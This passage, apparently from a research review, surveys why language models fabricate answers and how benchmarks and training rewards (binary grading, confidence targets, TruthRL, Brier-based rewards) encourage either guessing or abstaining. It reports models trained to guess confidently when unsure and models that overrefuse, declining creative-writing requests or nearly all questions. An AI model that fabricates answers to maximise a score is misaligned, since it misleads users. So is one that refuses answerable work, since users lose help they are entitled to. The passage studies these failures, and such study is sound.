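| BART with retrieved passages | 18.5 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |
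| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |

The score for the human answer comes from comparing it with other people's answers to the same question. Readers preferred the human answer to the system's by 68% to 14%, although the system's answer ranks higher in the table.

A better score doesn't fully solve the problem if the scorer is itself a model with gaps in its knowledge. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict how factual a biography or plot summary was, giving 2 points for each true fact and −3 for each false one. One learned from texts by GPT-3.5, which contained true facts that the reward model had no way to check. It learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores, and so encouraged the writing model to make more of them. The other learned from texts by its own base model, Llama 2 7B, whose claims about unfamiliar subjects were mostly false, so it scored unfamiliar claims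 low:

| Training | True facts, biographies | True facts, plots |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts | 53% | 54% |
| Reward model trained on its own base model's texts | 64% | 80% |

Models trained with the more cautious scorer wrote less specific text about unfamiliar subjects. For the film *The Whales of August*, the model trained with ordinary fine-tuning named a town and the characters, while the cautious model wrote only that the story is about two elderly sisters living together in Maine. The cautious model still produced at least as many true facts overall as the ordinary one.

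### Fitting the answers to the model

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) had the pretrained model answer every training question once and compared its answers with the references. It kept the correct answer as the target but added "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. The model therefore still learns to produce answers it doesn't know, but also learns to say that it is unsure of them.

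The evaluation ranked each model's answers by confidence and scored how highly the correct ones ranked, with 100 as a perfect score. For LLaMA-13B on MMLU subjects included in training, R-Tuning raised the score from 51.9 to 68.9. Most other gains on subjects covered in training were under a point. In two of the six tests on subjects left out of training, R-Tuning scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning. One of these was LLaMA-7B on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, where R-Tuning scored 74.6 and ordinary fine-tuning scored 78.1.

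A single answer is also a crude test of knowledge. A model guessing at random on four-option questions would be right a quarter of the time, and R-Tuning would label those correct guesses "sure". Zhang and colleagues also tried asking each question ten times and marking the half with the least consistent answers as unsure, which generally worked better.

"I am unsure" is less useful in a long answer, where the model may know some of the facts. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, instead changed the content of the answers. When Llama 2 7B wrote biographies using retrieved documents, 55% of the facts were correct, compared with 39% without the documents. But after fine-tuning on these document-based biographies, the model got 35.7% of facts correct, compared with 37.9% after fine-tuning on its own unaided ones. Preference training that favoured the document-based biographies over the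 unaided ones reduced accuracy to 23.5%.

FLAME therefore takes the answers to factual instructions from the pretrained model and keeps human answers for the rest, such as requests for stories. A later round of preference training rewards accuracy as well as helpfulness. With Llama 2 70B, FLAME raised the factual score for biographies by 5.6 points over the standard procedure, and the model followed instructions about equally well.

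The assumption that a model knows whatever it writes is doubtful. The unaided 7B model's biographies averaged 14.4 correct facts and 22.0 false ones, so training the model on its own biographies means training it mostly on false claims. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, found no benefit from FLAME's fine-tuning stage in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They compared it with UNIT, which deletes claims from human answers when the model gives them a low probability, and with their own method, Recall Rewrite.

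Recall Rewrite has a stronger model write five questions about each claim in a human answer, then asks the base model each question twice. A claim stays if the base model's answers support it on at least two questions and contradict it on no more than two. Otherwise the stronger model deletes the claim, and if too little of the answer is left, it writes a refusal. The result is like an input-conditioned reference, except that claims are kept based on what the base model knows instead of what its input contains.

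Becker and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model on each version of 3,468 answers and asked it for 500 biographies:

| Answers used in training | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite cut the number of unsupported claims from about 9,000 to about 2,000, but it also halved the number of supported ones, and the model refused half of the requests. On a test that mixed answerable questions with questions about invented things, the model declined 79% of the unanswerable ones, up from 51%, but a larger share of its refusals were mistaken. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions, and most of those were requests for creative writing.

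Another experiment, by Becker and colleagues, gives some of the most direct support for Schulman's hypothesis. They built three training sets from the same prompts, each with 302 refusals and 1,777 answers, and varied which factual claims the answers kept. When the model knew all the claims in its training answers, it refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies. It refused 13 when it knew half the claims and 4 when it knew none. A plausible reading is that refusals teach a model where its knowledge ends only if the other examples don't train it to state claims it doesn't know. The sets also differed somewhat in the number of claims per answer, and the experiment covered only one model and one dataset.

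All these methods need a new dataset for every model. Goldberg warned in 2023 that a model trained to copy ChatGPT's answers would learn to make up facts that only ChatGPT knew, and to decline questions it could have answered. Sorting the questions also takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million answers to categorise their dataset for a single model. The sorting can also go out of date during training. Their model lost many HighlyKnown answers while it learned Unknown ones, so an "I am sure" attached to those lost answers before training would be wrong.

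A model can also know a fact and fail to use it. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described a scientist in terms that fitted two people, added a fact that ruled one out, and asked models to choose between them. Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In many of the errors, the model had correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. A method that tests one claim at a time would count those facts as known and would not remove the errors.

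## Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know"

Developers compare models using standard tests called benchmarks. Most benchmarks count only right answers, so they would penalise a model like the one Gekhman and colleagues taught to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why models still fabricate after the later stages of training, which are partly meant to stop fabrication.

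### Why guessing always scores better

Kalai and colleagues define a grader as a rule that gives a score to every plausible response to a question. A grader is binary if it gives only 0 or 1, and gives 0 to every abstention. They represent the model's beliefs about which responses would score 1 as a probability distribution over binary graders. They show that no abstention has the highest expected score, whatever those beliefs are.

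Every binary grader gives 1 to at least one response, and the number of plausible responses is finite, so at least one response must have some chance of being right. Its expected score equals that chance, while an abstention scores 0. A model with no information about someone's birthday can name any date and expect 1/365 of a point. If the answer key contains a date, "sometime in autumn" also scores 0, even when it's true and is all the model knows.

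The result doesn't depend on how the model works. A search tool helps a model answer more questions correctly, but when the search finds nothing, guessing still scores better than saying "I don't know."

### The survey of popular benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks in mid-2025 to find out how common binary grading is. Eight came from HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combine existing tests. The other two, SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-level questions), have their own leaderboards.

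| How the benchmark scores a response | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH, MuSR | None |
| Comparison with a reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level), Humanity's Last Exam (partly multiple choice) | None |
| A program checks whether the text follows instructions | IFEval | None |
| The software patch passes its tests | SWE-bench | None |
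| A language model gives a mark from 1 to 10 | WildBench | Partial |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its grading instructions assign a 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with faults such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly fabricated answer. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong.

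The survey covers only prominent benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues note in the 2026 version of the paper that HELM includes hundreds of tests, and that in one of them, on social bias, the right answer to many questions is that nobody can tell. The ten benchmarks also differ in how closely they match the problem of unavailable facts. The solution to a mathematics problem follows from the question, so a wrong answer is usually a failed calculation. Questions about obscure facts match the problem most closely, because whoever wrote the answer key looked the fact up and the model may never have learned it.

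### Why pretraining is a separate cause

The same paper's argument about pretraining, which led to the earlier result on birthdays, involves no benchmark at all. It compares writing with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. Suppose a test for this task consists half of valid answers and half of wrong ones. A language model can act as the judge by accepting any answer to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

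error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − V/E − δ.

Here V is the largest number of valid answers to any question, and E is the smallest number of wrong ones. For birthdays, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364, so V/E is about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and likelihood training tends to keep it small. Because both terms are small, a model that can't reliably tell right dates from wrong ones, as with birthdays it hasn't seen, must also write false dates.

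This holds even if every sentence in the training text is true and the text contains many examples of "I don't know". Rescoring benchmarks would therefore not stop a newly pretrained model from making such errors. The benchmarks matter afterwards, when developers could train the model to abstain but would get lower scores for doing so. The proof also does not show that fabrication is inevitable in a finished product. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else would never fabricate, although it would be a poor model of its training text.

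### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose including a confidence target t in each question. They would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and explain that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). By the break-even formula given earlier, this penalty makes answering worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right exceeds t.

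Suppose a question asks when a certain bridge opened, and the model is 60% confident that the answer is 1932. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, and the 2026 version has the correct figure.) If the model answers, its expected score is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6,

so it should say "I don't know" and score 0. If the same question came with t = 0.5, the penalty would be 1 point and answering would be worth 0.2 on average. With t = 0, answering would be worth 0.6. The model's knowledge is the same in all three cases, but the best response changes with the instructions.

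Examiners have long deducted marks for wrong answers, but the newer part of the proposal is to tell the model the penalty. If a benchmark keeps its penalty secret, a heavier penalty favors more cautious models, and developers can reasonably dispute which penalty is fair. If the question states the penalty, a single model can do best at every setting by adjusting how often it answers. Kalai and colleagues call this ability "behavioral calibration", and an examiner can check it by comparing right and wrong answers at different values of t.

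They also want these targets in established benchmarks, including SWE-bench, rather than in another hallucination test. A developer can do badly on a specialised test and still lead the main rankings, where guessing raises scores.

### SimpleQA

Some benchmarks already record abstentions. In SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions, a language model grades each response as right, wrong or not attempted. Whether SimpleQA encourages guessing depends on which figure people quote. According to Kalai and colleagues, many quote accuracy alone, contrary to the intentions of SimpleQA's creators.

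They tested two OpenAI models on it, first with the plain questions and then with an instruction to make a best guess:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

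On the plain questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. A penalty of just 0.09 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. GPT-5-mini also has the higher F-score, SimpleQA's own metric, by 0.23 to 0.21. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini has higher accuracy too, so its lower accuracy on the plain questions came from caution, not from knowing less.

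Humanity's Last Exam asks models to state their confidence in each answer and reports how far that confidence is from their actual success rate. Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure fabrication. A model that states 0% confidence in every answer gets a perfect calibration score if all its answers are wrong and the worst possible score if they are all right.

### AA-Omniscience and the rankings of late 2026

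Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests and ranks AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions from economically important fields, in November 2025. Its main score, the index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. At launch, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Anthropic's Claude models led the index because they gave fewer wrong answers. Even the leading models scored only slightly above 0.

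Later leaderboards show how much this scoring affects the order. In the spring of 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model but placed it third on the index. Around September, Artificial Analysis had Claude Fable 5.1 first on accuracy and GPT-6 Astra first on the index, though by a single point. After the release of Claude Fable 5.2 in November, Artificial Analysis had that model first on both:

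| Leaderboard | Most accurate model | Right | Wrong | Its index | Highest index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 20 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 |
| About September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 43 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 |

The share of wrong answers in the table is accuracy minus the index. The spring result is the clearest reversal. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was no more than 56% accurate, so it answered at most about 23% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5. The rows are less useful for measuring progress over time because Artificial Analysis revised the questions in October.

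By November, a one-point penalty no longer changed which model came first, but a heavier one still could. With the same answers, Fable 5.2 would score 43 if it lost 3 points for each mistake and −29 if it lost 9. In the second case, a model that declined every question would beat it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate on the November leaderboard. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right.

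AA-Omniscience also counts towards the company's general ranking, the Intelligence Index. Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on October 27, gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucinations 5%. The main ranking now includes some credit for abstaining, which is a small step towards what Kalai and colleagues want. A second composite from Artificial Analysis, the Decision Index, uses the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline.

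### Do benchmark scores shape models?

A scoring rule can affect a model only if developers train on the benchmark or use it to choose between versions. Kalai and colleagues reply that developers use scores throughout their work, when they select data, architectures and training methods. To show what this does, they tried a simple way of reducing fabrication on SimpleQA. The model answers each question twice and then checks whether its two answers agree. If they don't, it says "I don't know". The table compares ordinary answers with checked ones:

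| Model | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 |

The check lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it in each case, but would adopt it in each case if every mistake lost a point. The penalty also moves Claude Opus 4.5 from last place to second among the models run without the check.

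This shows what a developer who chose by accuracy would do, but not how often real developers choose that way. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it had lower accuracy on SimpleQA than the earlier o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the first language models, and this happened while binary grading was the norm. Accuracy scores are therefore one of several pressures on developers, and the experiment doesn't measure how strong that pressure is.

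### Needless refusals

A penalty for mistakes can also lead a model to decline questions it could have answered. Around September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, at 1%. A model can reach such a rate by declining nearly every question, so the rate alone is a poor guide to usefulness.

This is less of a problem for a score that also counts right answers. With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, a model that is 80% sure and declines gives up an expected 0.6 points. GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA suggest most of its refusals were justified. When it had to guess, its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so about 9% of the extra answers were right.

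Combining separate rates can bring the problem back. Suppose a model gets 79 questions right and 12 wrong and declines 9, which is close to Fable 5.2's result. Its hallucination rate is 12/21, or 57.1%. If it then answers one of the nine declined questions correctly, the rate rises to 12/20, or 60%, because the denominator excludes correct answers. In the Intelligence Index, the extra right answer would add 0.10 points for accuracy. If the score for avoiding hallucinations is 100% minus the hallucination rate, the model would lose 0.14 points there, so the correct answer would lower its overall score.

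Choosing the size of the penalty is harder than avoiding such quirks. If t is 0.9, a model should withhold an answer it is 80% sure of, even though many users would want to see it. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of an elevator. Stating the confidence threshold lets an examiner test both low-stakes and high-stakes situations without deciding which is typical. But as Kalai and colleagues concede, people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so benchmarks without one are closer to ordinary use.

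### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

Kalai and colleagues also tested the four models in the table above with the scoring rule stated alongside each SimpleQA question, expressed as credit for abstaining instead of a penalty. When the rule was equivalent to a one-point penalty, the models' scores without the consistency check were 3 to 20 points higher than on the plain questions. They report that, in all cases but one, models abstained more as the target rose. This is more encouraging than the result in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, where the stated reward made little difference.

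The models still abstained far too rarely. At targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. The consistency check raised scores at every target, which Kalai and colleagues present as a reason to adopt it. But at a target of zero, abstaining would have been pointless, so they used a different procedure that picked the better of the two answers.

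A model might answer too often because it overestimates its chance of being right, or because it has signs that it can't answer and answers anyway. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found evidence of the second cause in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers' questions included some with no definite answer, some about passages that didn't contain the answer, and some that needed a document they had removed.

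Before a model writes its first token, it computes a score for every token it could write. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive margin means the model leans towards answering, and the margin's sign matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

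To find which components of the models controlled this choice, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each one and trained the gates to separate the two kinds of question. Typically, only about 5% of the components mattered. Those that promoted answering were in the earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying the first group tenfold almost eliminated mistaken abstentions, but amplifying the second group even a thousandfold left the number of unsupported answers largely unchanged.

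A small classifier that read these components directly was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the margin at deciding when to answer, and it made 2.5 times fewer mistaken abstentions. So the models contained information about their own limits that they did not fully use. The signal is imperfect, though, so some of the 27% may still be questions that a model couldn't recognise as unanswerable. These tests also used unanswerable questions with no stated penalty, on models much smaller than the leading ones. They may explain why mentioning penalties in the prompt has a limited effect, but they don't test whether doing so changes the balance between the two groups of components.

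## Reinforcement learning with and without credit for abstaining

In reinforcement learning, the score changes the model directly, whereas a benchmark score affects a model only through its developers' choices. The model attempts each training question several times, a grader compares each attempt with the reference answer, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The usual reward is 1 point for a match and 0 for anything else.

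GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method, compares attempts at the same question with one another. Training strengthens or weakens an attempt with reward r according to its advantage,

A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question it can't answer. Two guesses happen to be right, four are wrong, and two attempts say "I don't know". The table compares the usual reward with one that deducts a point for a wrong answer:

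| Attempts | Right-or-wrong reward | Advantage | Three-level reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 lucky guesses | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.51 |
| 4 wrong guesses | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| 2 abstentions | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |

Under the right-or-wrong reward, training weakens the abstentions and the wrong guesses equally. If no guess had been right, all eight attempts would have scored 0 and training would have changed nothing. So this reward never strengthens an abstention, but it strengthens a lucky guess, which the grader cannot distinguish from knowledge. Over thousands of questions, the model learns to always give an answer.

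### Refusals before and after training

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured this loss with mathematics problems that lack necessary information. In one example, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. Many lists fit this description because the example omits the original problem's statement that the list starts with 1. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered that 37 was erased.

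The researchers trained four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition problems. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but such replies earned no reward. On three sets of unanswerable questions, all four models refused less often after training. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems labelled by people, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three models' rates fell to 1% or less.

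As a remedy, they replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. The reward was now 1 for solving a solvable problem or for saying "I don't know" to an unsolvable one, and 0 otherwise. The table compares ordinary training with this mixture. SelfAware contains unanswerable factual questions, such as where all the aliens are, and AMC 2023 is a set of 40 solvable competition problems:

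| Model | UMWP refused | SelfAware refused | AMC 2023 solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |

Accuracy fell less on most of the other mathematics tests. The 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly improved on UMWP, reaching 4%, and needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems before it refused reliably.

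Shi and colleagues conclude from the SelfAware results that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But they didn't test any answerable factual questions, and a model that refused every factual question would also do well on SelfAware.

The reward also teaches the model to refuse problems that may be unsolvable, rather than all problems it can't solve. Let u be the probability that a problem is unsolvable, and p the model's chance of solving it if it is solvable. Refusing earns u on average, and answering earns (1 − u)p. When a problem is plainly solvable but too hard for the model, u is close to zero, so guessing still earns more on average. When the model can't tell the two kinds apart and a tenth of the problems are unsolvable, it should answer whenever p exceeds 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. If half are unsolvable, refusing is always at least as good as answering.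 This may be why accuracy fell as the share of unsolvable problems rose. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% when no problems were unsolvable to 45% when half were.

### A point off for wrong answers

The three-level reward in the first table comes from *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering breaks even with abstaining when the probability of being right is one half. GRPO reproduces this threshold within each group of attempts. An abstention scores 0, so training strengthens it whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones and make the group's average reward negative. *TruthRL* says that training discourages abstention in any group that contains a right answer, but in the example above training strengthens abstention despite two right answers.

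They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with each type of reward. They then tested the models with and without web pages to consult, and told them to answer "I don't know" when uncertain:

| Web pages | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| No | Right-or-wrong reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| No | Three-level reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
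| Yes | None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Yes | Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Yes | Three-level reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

When the model answered without web pages, the right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstentions, raising right answers by 2.7 percentage points and wrong answers by 12.7. With web pages, which often contain the answer, the same reward reduced errors slightly because the model became better at finding it.

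The three-level reward lowered accuracy by about 4 points in both settings compared with the right-or-wrong reward. In the setting with web pages, the model trained with the three-level reward scores higher overall if each wrong answer loses more than 0.18 points. On a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, that model declined to answer 84.5% and got the other 15.5% wrong, while the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward got nearly all of them wrong.

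Wei and colleagues also tried giving a full point for abstaining on questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. This made the three-level version slightly worse. They suggest the list of unknown questions goes out of date as the model learns, which is also a weakness of sorting questions before fine-tuning.

Preference training, the approach used to suppress comparisons in X-ray reports, worked less well here. With fixed pairs of responses, the model still got 43.7% of the questions wrong. Generating new pairs after each round reduced the error rate to 29.5% by the third round, but it rose again in the fourth.

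### How much credit to give

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept the values of 1 and −1 and varied the credit for abstaining, a. The break-even probability is then (a + 1)/2. They trained two small models on four-option questions from medical entrance exams:

| Credit a | Break-even | Granite 2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / declined |
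|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% |

At a = −0.5, the break-even probability is 25%, the same as the chance of blindly guessing the right answer among four options, so the models had nothing to gain by abstaining and never abstained.

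The arithmetic also explains why Granite collapsed into abstaining on every question. If a model cannot distinguish the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, it scores best by answering all of them when its average accuracy is above the break-even, and none when it is below. Before training, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly when it had no option to decline, which is below its break-even of 50%. Qwen answered 67.5% correctly, just above its break-even of 65%, and did not collapse. Llama was about as accurate on CRAG as Granite was on these exams, and its break-even was also 50%, but it declined only 24% of the questions, presumably because it was better at distinguishing the ones it would get right.

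The benefit of Qwen's caution depends on the penalty for errors. Trained with a credit of 0.3 for abstaining, Qwen scored 37.7 points when its wrong answers were subtracted from its right ones. The untrained model, given the option to decline, scored 38.1. If each error counted double, the trained model would lead by 27.4 to 10.8. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

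Wei and colleagues ran a similar comparison and prefer a credit of 0. Their model got 57.7% of the questions right and 26.9% wrong with a credit of −0.5, 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong with a credit of 0, and 50.5% right and 15.8% wrong with a credit of 0.5. They ranked the versions by right answers minus wrong ones, which scores answers the same way as training with a credit of 0. If the evaluation also gave half a point for abstaining, the version trained with that credit would come first, with 51.6 points to 49.2 for the version trained with a credit of 0.

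#### When the grader rejects right answers

Wei and colleagues' model declined almost every question when they replaced the language model that graded its answers with a simple rule-based checker. It got 3.6% of the questions wrong and essentially none right. Wei and colleagues say the language-model grader gives more reliable and finer-grained feedback. The model probably stopped answering because the checker rejected correct answers that were worded differently from the reference. This lowers the chance that an answer is accepted, and once that chance falls below one half, abstaining has a higher expected reward even when the model could answer correctly.

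#### When the model never tries abstaining

Training can't strengthen a response that the model never produces. On open-ended mathematics problems, the untrained Granite model said "I don't know" 0.03% of the time. After reinforcement learning with a credit of −0.25 for abstaining, it solved 66% of the problems, got 34% wrong and never abstained.

Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned Granite on data in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning with a credit of −0.5 for abstaining, the model was right on 35% of problems, wrong on 26% and declined to answer 39%. They consider this a good trade-off compared with the untrained model, which was right on 46% and wrong on 54%. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, however, the share of wrong answers was 8 percentage points lower and the share of right answers was 31 points lower.

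Fine-tuning on refusals can also make a model refuse too often on other kinds of questions. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model fine-tuned to say "I don't know" to CRAG questions it couldn't answer declined 91.3% of a set of school mathematics problems. The model trained with the three-level reward declined 2.7% of them and solved 84.6%.

### Paying for honest confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write a confidence q between 0 and 1 after each answer. With C equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

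R = C − (q − C)².

The second term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so a model whose chance of being right is p maximizes its expected reward by reporting q = p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

The captioner with a 40% chance of being right about Leeds earns 0.16 on average if it names Leeds and reports 40% confidence, and −0.2 if it reports 100%. But even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns slightly more than zero, so the captioner still has an incentive to guess, though no longer to claim false certainty.

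Some proper scoring rules fail here. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, the expected reward for an honest report is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative when p is below about 0.65. In that range, the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer and report 0% confidence, which scores 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded rule, suitably scaled, avoids this problem.

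The training questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on two of the supplied paragraphs. The researchers removed one of the two from a third of the questions and both from another third, but still graded the model against the original answers. Many answers were therefore missing from the input, and the model had to learn to report lower confidence in those cases.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
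|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had a calibration error of 0.37 and an accuracy of 0.63 on HotpotQA. These add up to 1, as they would if its stated confidence were 100% for every answer.

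The confidence reward nearly eliminated the gap but lowered accuracy by about a point. On unfamiliar tests, the gap still averaged 21 points. A separate classifier, trained to judge the answers of the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07. However, it requires running a second large model.

Wei and colleagues rightly object that even a perfectly calibrated model gives false answers if it always answers. But a reader or a program can discard any answer below a chosen confidence and set a different threshold for each use, whereas a model trained with a fixed penalty has one threshold built in.

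### A grader that only penalises contradictions

All these rewards pay for agreement with a reference. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tested one that doesn't. Their grader retrieves passages from web pages that the model hasn't seen and compares the whole response with them. The "binary retrieval-augmented reward" is

r = 1 if the response does not contradict the passages, and r = 0 if it does.

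At one point the paper defines a correct response as one in which all the information is supported by evidence, but the reward is more lenient. The grader's instructions give a score of 1 to a response that adds information missing from the passages, as long as it doesn't contradict them. They also don't count omissions as errors, so "I don't know" earns as much as the right answer.

In the wedding example, the grader could have the photographer's caption, which gives the town as Leeds. "A wedding outside a stone church" and "A wedding in Leeds" would each score 1, and "A wedding in York" would score 0. If the grader catches a false town with probability d, then naming a town that is right with probability p scores 1 − (1 − p)d on average, which is never more than the 1 point for leaving it out. So a grader can have facts the model lacks without giving it a reason to guess.

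The weakness is that the reward doesn't discourage inventing details the caption leaves out, although it doesn't encourage it either. For example, "A wedding with eighty guests" also scores 1 if the caption doesn't give the number of guests.

#### Why the model still answers

Since a wrong answer is the only way to lose a point, a model could score perfectly by saying nothing. What keeps it answering is a penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one Gao discusses. With penalty strength β, the best policy for a single prompt is

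π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the original model's probability of response y. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, wrongly 70% and with "I don't know" 10%. With β = 0.001, the wrong answers all but disappear, while the other two keep their ratio of two to one. The trained model would answer correctly two thirds of the time and abstain one third of the time. On a new question it can't remove only the wrong answers, so it has to rely on whatever signs of uncertainty it has learned to recognise.

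Chen and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B this way on requests from real conversations and tested it on two sets of short questions. PopQA asks about people, places and works of varying fame, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions:

| Test | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 20.4% → 18.0% | 71.2% → 26.8% | 8.4% → 55.2% | 22.3% → 40.2% |
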